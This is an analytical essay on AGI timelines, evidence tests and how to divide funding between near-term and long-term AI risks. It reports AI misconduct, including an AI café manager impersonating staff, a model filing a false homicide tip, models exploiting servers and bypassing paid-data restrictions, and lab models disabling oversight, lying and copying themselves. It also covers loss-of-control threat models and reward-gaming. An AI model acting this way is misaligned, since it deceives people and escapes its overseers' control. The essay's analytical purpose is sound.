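The table's row on tasks without an automatic check is the most useful for testing most sceptics' arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the answers, as in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated. If current methods can reach general intelligence, skills from those fields should carry over to management, strategy and research. Otherwise, AI could become superhuman at programming while remaining mediocre at management.

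Rob Wiblin's July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and impersonated employees to try to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. It is hard to say how badly the AI did without a comparison group of human beginners running the same café, because most new cafés that people open also close within a few years.

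AI also did poorly on AA-Briefcase, a test made up of a month's office work based on thousands of disorganised files. The best model fully completed only about 3% of the tasks. Wiblin thinks AI is improving at messy work, but says no existing test can show whether its performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on tidy work. One difficulty is that test scores have no common unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that a small rise in a score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, so ten points on a programming test can't be compared with ten points on a management test.

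METR's November results include two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

An assessor can learn little from one test of this kind until someone repeats it with newer models. Suppose a model has to pick the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs that experts have already judged. It agrees with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 75% for other people in the field and 50% for guessing. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the model is probably slightly better than guessing and clearly worse than people.

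If newer models did no better, despite AI's enormous progress in mathematics in the meantime, that would be more informative than the 60%. Such a result might have a 70% chance if good judgement requires a new method, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.75, which would raise a 50% probability that the sceptics are right to 64%. The result shouldn't raise that probability much further, because the test is small and experts may be wrong about which proposals would work. A model that agreed with the experts less often might even have better judgement.

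A developer could test the question much more directly by training a model further on mathematics and programming alone. Experts would grade the model's business plans and research proposals from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. A large improvement would be strong evidence for the scaling view, and no improvement would be strong evidence that gains from current training do not spread to such work. Wiblin suspects that the companies already know more about this from their own experiments, but they have not published it.

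### What a ten-billion-dollar training run could show

Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. In early 2026, the largest runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Both sides expect a $10 billion run to lower the loss and raise test scores, but they disagree about whether the model would also improve at unfamiliar problems, reasoning about causes and long chains of steps. If models remained brittle in these areas despite a huge increase in computing power, the case for a new method would be much stronger.

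A smaller version of this experiment has already happened. Wiblin repeats rumours that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is about five times as large as the company's previous models. With Mythos, Anthropic's combined benchmark index showed about six months' worth of progress in three months, and progress returned to its earlier rate over the following two months. This fits the idea that larger training runs still improve models. But the index consists of benchmarks, so the jump doesn't show whether Mythos also improved at messy work.

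A disappointing result would also be ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032, so a $10 billion training run might do badly for lack of data even if the method was sound. To find out, a developer could train models of several sizes on the same data and check whether the larger ones still performed better.

Sarma and colleagues also list five indicators for governments to follow: reasoning on new problems, automation of AI research, economic benefits, spending on computing, and dangerous abilities such as hacking. Only reasoning and the returns to computing are direct evidence of whether current methods suffice. Small economic effects and dangerous abilities are compatible with either view.

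The reasoning indicator has already changed a lot. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that leading models were well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, and by the autumn the best scores on both were above 90%. Believers in scaling would have expected this more than sceptics would. But neither test fully meets the rule about secrecy, since developers could train on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 and OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems. Sarma and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation.

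### Do worriers and sceptics expect different evidence?

Better tests will help only if people disagree about what the tests will show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) examined this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group, all experts in the subject, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

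The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe after learning it. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

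Even evidence that sounds dramatic can have such a small effect. Someone who already expects dangerous abilities by 2030 learns little when they appear, while a sceptic may accept that the abilities are real and still expect people to keep control of them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups' expectations for the next few years explained little of their disagreement, while differences about the longer term and how the world generally works explained more.

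The study was about catastrophe, so it does not show that tests of AI's abilities are useless. Someone who doubts that language models can learn on the job should change their mind if one does, whatever they think about extinction. But an assessor shouldn't expect the seven tests to settle how dangerous AGI would be. The groups' views were much closer about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median answer was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

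## How should effort be divided between near-term and long-term risks?

Governments, charities and AI companies have to divide their money and staff before anyone knows whether current methods will reach general intelligence. Arguments that these methods cannot reach it should affect only part of that decision, because many AI risks do not depend on general intelligence.

### Harms that need no general intelligence

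The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Several of the risks it describes are already causing harm. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological or chemical weapon.

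AI can cause harm through surveillance and bias with even less intelligence. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. That software couldn't hold a conversation or do most intellectual work.

Job loss is partly an exception. According to Bengio and colleagues, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, though others found fewer young people working in the most affected occupations. All this evidence dates from before December 2025. Economists disagree about future employment largely because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, which is close to the economic definition of AGI. An argument that current methods cannot reach AGI is therefore a reason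 to worry less about mass unemployment, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a translator who has already lost clients.

### A broken signature scheme and a false tip

An incident from 2026 shows what AI can do without being general. Digital signatures let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for an American signature standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

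HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until Claude did. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had yet put HAWK into use. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it. Wetmore, who works for the security company Entrust, sees the episode as proof that public review works.

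The researcher who supervised Claude was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice, but people still chose the target. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, Claude at first responded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and a researcher had to urge it several times to keep trying. A system that needs this much prompting could hardly run a company by itself, but a criminal could prompt it too, and might choose a cipher that banks use.

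Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Paying more people to check such findings and fix the flaws would be useful regardless of when AGI arrives.

The second incident involved a smaller model and a much easier task. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page that described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid using forms.

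The Associated Press's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In other tests, Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data that the owners charged for. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

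None of this required much intelligence. The precautions that would have helped are also simple, such as listing the actions a model may take instead of those it may not, and having somebody read the logs promptly. More capable systems will need the same precautions, so this work on present problems also reduces long-term risk.

### How much generality does losing control require?

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They say this would happen only if a system had the necessary abilities, tended to use them against human control, and was deployed where it had the opportunity to do so. The abilities include long-term planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, recognising tests and copying itself. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough.

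Laboratory experiments have found simple forms of some of these abilities. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. In another case, a model copied to a new server files that researchers had presented as its own code and parameters. But the models that evaluators tested could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks. That reason has since weakened, because the best models can now finish software tasks that take a person a working week.

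Newer reviews are still cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) describes the evidence as being about separate abilities, not as showing that current systems could cause a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that this evidence is scattered and many evaluators publish scores without explaining what the scores imply about the risk.

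Some ways of losing control require much less generality than others. The last column here is a rough judgement:

| Scenario | What the AI needs | Does it need general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over more and more decisions and cannot easily take them back | To be cheap and useful enough for people to depend on it | No |
| Somebody deliberately releases an agent that copies itself and steals money | Hacking, self-copying and the ability to avoid shutdown | Probably not |
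| An AI inside a company sabotages safety tests or the training of its successor | Excellent programming and AI research, plus deception | Only in part |
| An AI takes lasting control despite organised human resistance | All of the above, plus long-term planning, persuasion and a supply of electricity and chips | Probably most of it |

The argument that current methods cannot reach general intelligence is most reassuring about the last scenario. It is less reassuring about sabotage inside an AI company, because a system that would run a café badly might still be very good at AI research. If that system influenced how its developers trained the next one, the next one might have the abilities the first one lacked.

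### Present harms, resilience or an emergency?

Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, want to prioritize harms that are happening now. In March 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, they and their co-authors replied that the harms come from companies' choices, and called for rules on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year, citing harms such as wrongful arrests and fake pornography. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, took the same side and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

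One advantage of this position is that the victims are identifiable and a regulator can find out whether a remedy has worked. The position also doesn't depend on the claim that language models only stitch words together, since a man in a police cell needs help even if AGI will arrive next year. The certainty of present harms is a strong reason to spend money on them, but it doesn't show that they are larger than a small chance of catastrophe, so it is a weak reason to spend nothing on anything else.

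In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies, laws and habits adapt slowly. They also expect people to stay in control, and consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful aims of its own, the most speculative risk they discuss. They mainly recommend making society resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover from it. They are wary of restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and a failure at any one of those companies would affect everyone.

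They give the example of an AI asked to write a persuasive email. The AI can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse harmful requests is a weak defence. Email filters and warnings to users work better. The false murder tip supports their view, since the model's instructions failed but an ordinary spam filter worked. So does HAWK, because public review gave people a chance to find the flaw before anyone relied on the scheme.

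Resilience is less useful against irreversible harm. A bank can refund fraud victims and improve its filters, but people who permanently lost control of AI would not get another chance to control it. Slow adoption also gives less protection if the danger arises inside the company that built the system, before the system has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for risks that don't require general intelligence.

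Others think there is very little time left. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Earlier, in 2018, he argued that progress would be continuous and that weaker systems would transform the economy first, as Sarma and colleagues recount. His warning deserves only moderate weight as a forecast because other experts disagree with him.

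Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores, whether or not they have helped anyone, and that they are learning to game the grading. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that provides evidence for this in much weaker systems. Human feedback made the systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. This is already a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, so research on it could help with both near-term and long-term risks.

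The best argument for acting on short timelines is that if AGI arrives in 2028, nobody can do the work later, whereas researchers would have many more years to prepare for AGI in 2045. But some useful projects, such as training a new generation of government experts, take longer than three years, and nobody would start them if everybody planned only for the next three years.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

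Critics of the focus on extinction often say that it draws attention away from present harms, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments, beginning in February 2024, with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they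 also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about extinction had the expected effect on views of extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of reading about extinction | Result after adjusting for the number of tests |
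|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Clear increase |
| Capability, third experiment (1 to 5) | +0.12 | Not significant |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1 to 10) | +0.36 | Not significant |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.07 | Not significant |
| Impact, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Borderline (p = 0.051) |
| Impact, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11 | Not significant |

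The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she was probably not hoping to defend those fears.

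This is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make people less worried about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about budgets. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and charities have limited money. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. The critics could point to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other assessments that cover those subjects, such as one by a United Nations panel. Whether the subjects lose attention overall depends on how well the other assessments cover them.

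In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". People who campaign about extinction risk from AI may even benefit from talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

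### Preparing too early and too late

Sarma and colleagues compare the harm of preparing too late for AGI with the harm of preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may respond with chaotic regulation. If governments prepare now and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, the loss seems smaller, because skilled evaluators and good monitoring would be useful anyway.

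Preparing too early also does harm that is harder to see. Complicated rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers. Restrictions on openly available models may leave power with a few developers, and limits on AI tools may hamper people who use them to defend computer networks. Nobody can count the inventions researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that if a possible catastrophe always outweighs other harms, it can justify almost any precaution.

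They therefore recommend starting with measures that are useful on any timeline. For governments, these include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking trends and setting up forums for international coordination. Other measures make sense only on certain timelines, such as imposing strict safety requirements in the next few years if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it is not.

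One of their recommendations is steady support for American AI research and computing infrastructure whatever the timeline, so that the United States keeps its lead. This is a safe choice on every timeline only for people who already want AI to advance quickly. Somebody who shares Christiano's fears would see faster AI progress as part of the danger.

Governments should also base different policies on different evidence. They should take security measures when a dangerous ability first appears, even if only in a laboratory, so they need access to systems before release. They can adjust help for workers in response to measurable changes in employment and wages. However, unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up, so governments have to build them before they know how many people will need them.

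Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, or can complete software projects lasting several weeks. But they advise against making any response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. People also disagree about what each milestone means when it arrives. A government could decide in advance which policies to review at each milestone, without committing to an outcome.

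They also summarise what each camp's beliefs imply for policy:

| Camp | Expected timing | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough, with incremental improvements | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety; prepare for rapid social change |
| Scaling helps, but AGI needs targeted new ideas | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily; watch key indicators |
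| Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Concentrate on governing narrow AI; avoid the costs of overpreparing; invest in varied approaches to AI |
| Technical progress may be fast, but its economic effects will be slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Distinguish ability from impact; respond to changes in the labour market as they happen |

This advice suits someone who is sure which camp is right. Someone with doubts should combine the rows, because even the most sceptical forecast in the earlier worked example left a 24% chance of AGI by the end of 2035. If current methods are a dead end, funding varied approaches, as the third camp is advised to do, is a good way to find the missing method sooner. A government that did this without also studying the safety of those approaches could increase the long-term risk.

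### Dividing a budget

Suppose that a funder finds the sceptics fairly convincing and adopts their weights for what AGI requires, which lowers her chance of AGI by the end of 2035 from 61% to 48%. If the value of long-term work is proportional to that chance, it falls by about a fifth:

1 − 48/61 ≈ 21%

A funder might think that AGI would bring a 5% chance of disaster. If the arguments against current methods lower her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 from about 60% to 48%, her estimate of the risk of disaster by then falls from about 3% to 2.4%. If she thought a 3% risk justified a large programme, she has little reason to close it at 2.4%.

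How much money she should move depends on how quickly additional spending becomes less useful. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, she should give everything to whichever type of work did more good per dollar, and a fall of a fifth would either reverse her decision completely or leave it unchanged. Usually, though, the best projects get money first and later ones achieve less. A simple way to represent this is:

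value = a × ln(x) + b × ln(1 − x)

Here x is the share of the budget for long-term work, and a and b are the importance of long-term and near-term work. The logarithm means that each doubling of spending on one type of work adds the same amount of value. The best share is then:

x = a / (a + b)

If long-term and near-term work have equal weight at first, the best split of the budget is even. If the weight on long-term work then falls by 21%, its best share falls from 50% to 44%. That share falls to 38% if returns diminish more slowly, so that value grows with the square root of spending.

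This calculation ignores what other funders spend. If they already spend $100 million on near-term work and $10 million on long-term work, and a and b are equal, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in long-term work, because that field has a tenth of the money. After the sceptical argument, it still does 7.9 times as much. A donor with a few thousand dollars should therefore give it all to long-term work both before and after hearing the argument. If the amounts were reversed, she should give it all to near-term work in both cases. Neglect also varies within each category. Banks spend heavily on preventing fraud because they lose money to it, but few organisations have a similar incentive to help people whom faulty software wrongly accuses.

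The argument has a larger effect on which long-term work she should choose. Some of it, such as looking for signs of deception in a language model's written reasoning, may be useless if AGI comes from a very different method. The two forecasts break down like this:

| How AGI arrives by the end of 2035 | Original forecast | Sceptical forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through current methods | 40% | 16% | Falls by 60% |
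| Through a new method or a body | 21% | 32% | Rises by about half |
| Either way | 61% | 48% | Falls by 21% |

Research that helps only with current methods loses 60% of its value, while the value of research that helps only with other methods rises by about half. If research on current methods would keep half its usefulness under a new method, its value falls by only a little over a third. A funder persuaded by the sceptics should therefore move some money from studying language models to studying other types of AI, and to precautions that work for any type, such as limiting what a system can do on the internet.

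Dates matter as well. Most insufficiency arguments make AGI in the next few years much less likely but leave plenty of room for it later. Suppose the original 61% consists of 20% for the first three years and 41% for the rest, and the sceptical 48% consists of 10% and 38%. If work done today is three times as valuable when AGI comes early, because nobody will have time to do it later, the value of that work falls by:

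1 − (3 × 0.10 + 0.38) / (3 × 0.20 + 0.41) ≈ 33%

However, AGI that does not arrive by 2035 may arrive in 2040. Counting only the years to 2035 exaggerates the loss in value for slow projects, such as training experts, that would still be useful in 2040.

Some projects reduce both kinds of risk. If half of a project's value comes from preventing near-term harm, a 21% fall in the value of its long-term benefits lowers its total value by only about 11%. Better monitoring of AI agents is a good candidate because it would have revealed the false murder tip sooner and might also reveal much more harmful behavior in the future.

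The most difficult judgement is the starting assumption that a and b are equal. To set these values, the funder has to compare preventing a number of wrongful arrests with slightly reducing the chance of a catastrophe, and she can't get the answer from a forecast of AGI. New evidence might settle some of the dispute about extinction, which is mostly about forecasts and causes. But values and definitions played a much larger part when the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied disagreed about AI companions. One guest cited measured reductions in loneliness. Another did not dispute the measurements but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered.
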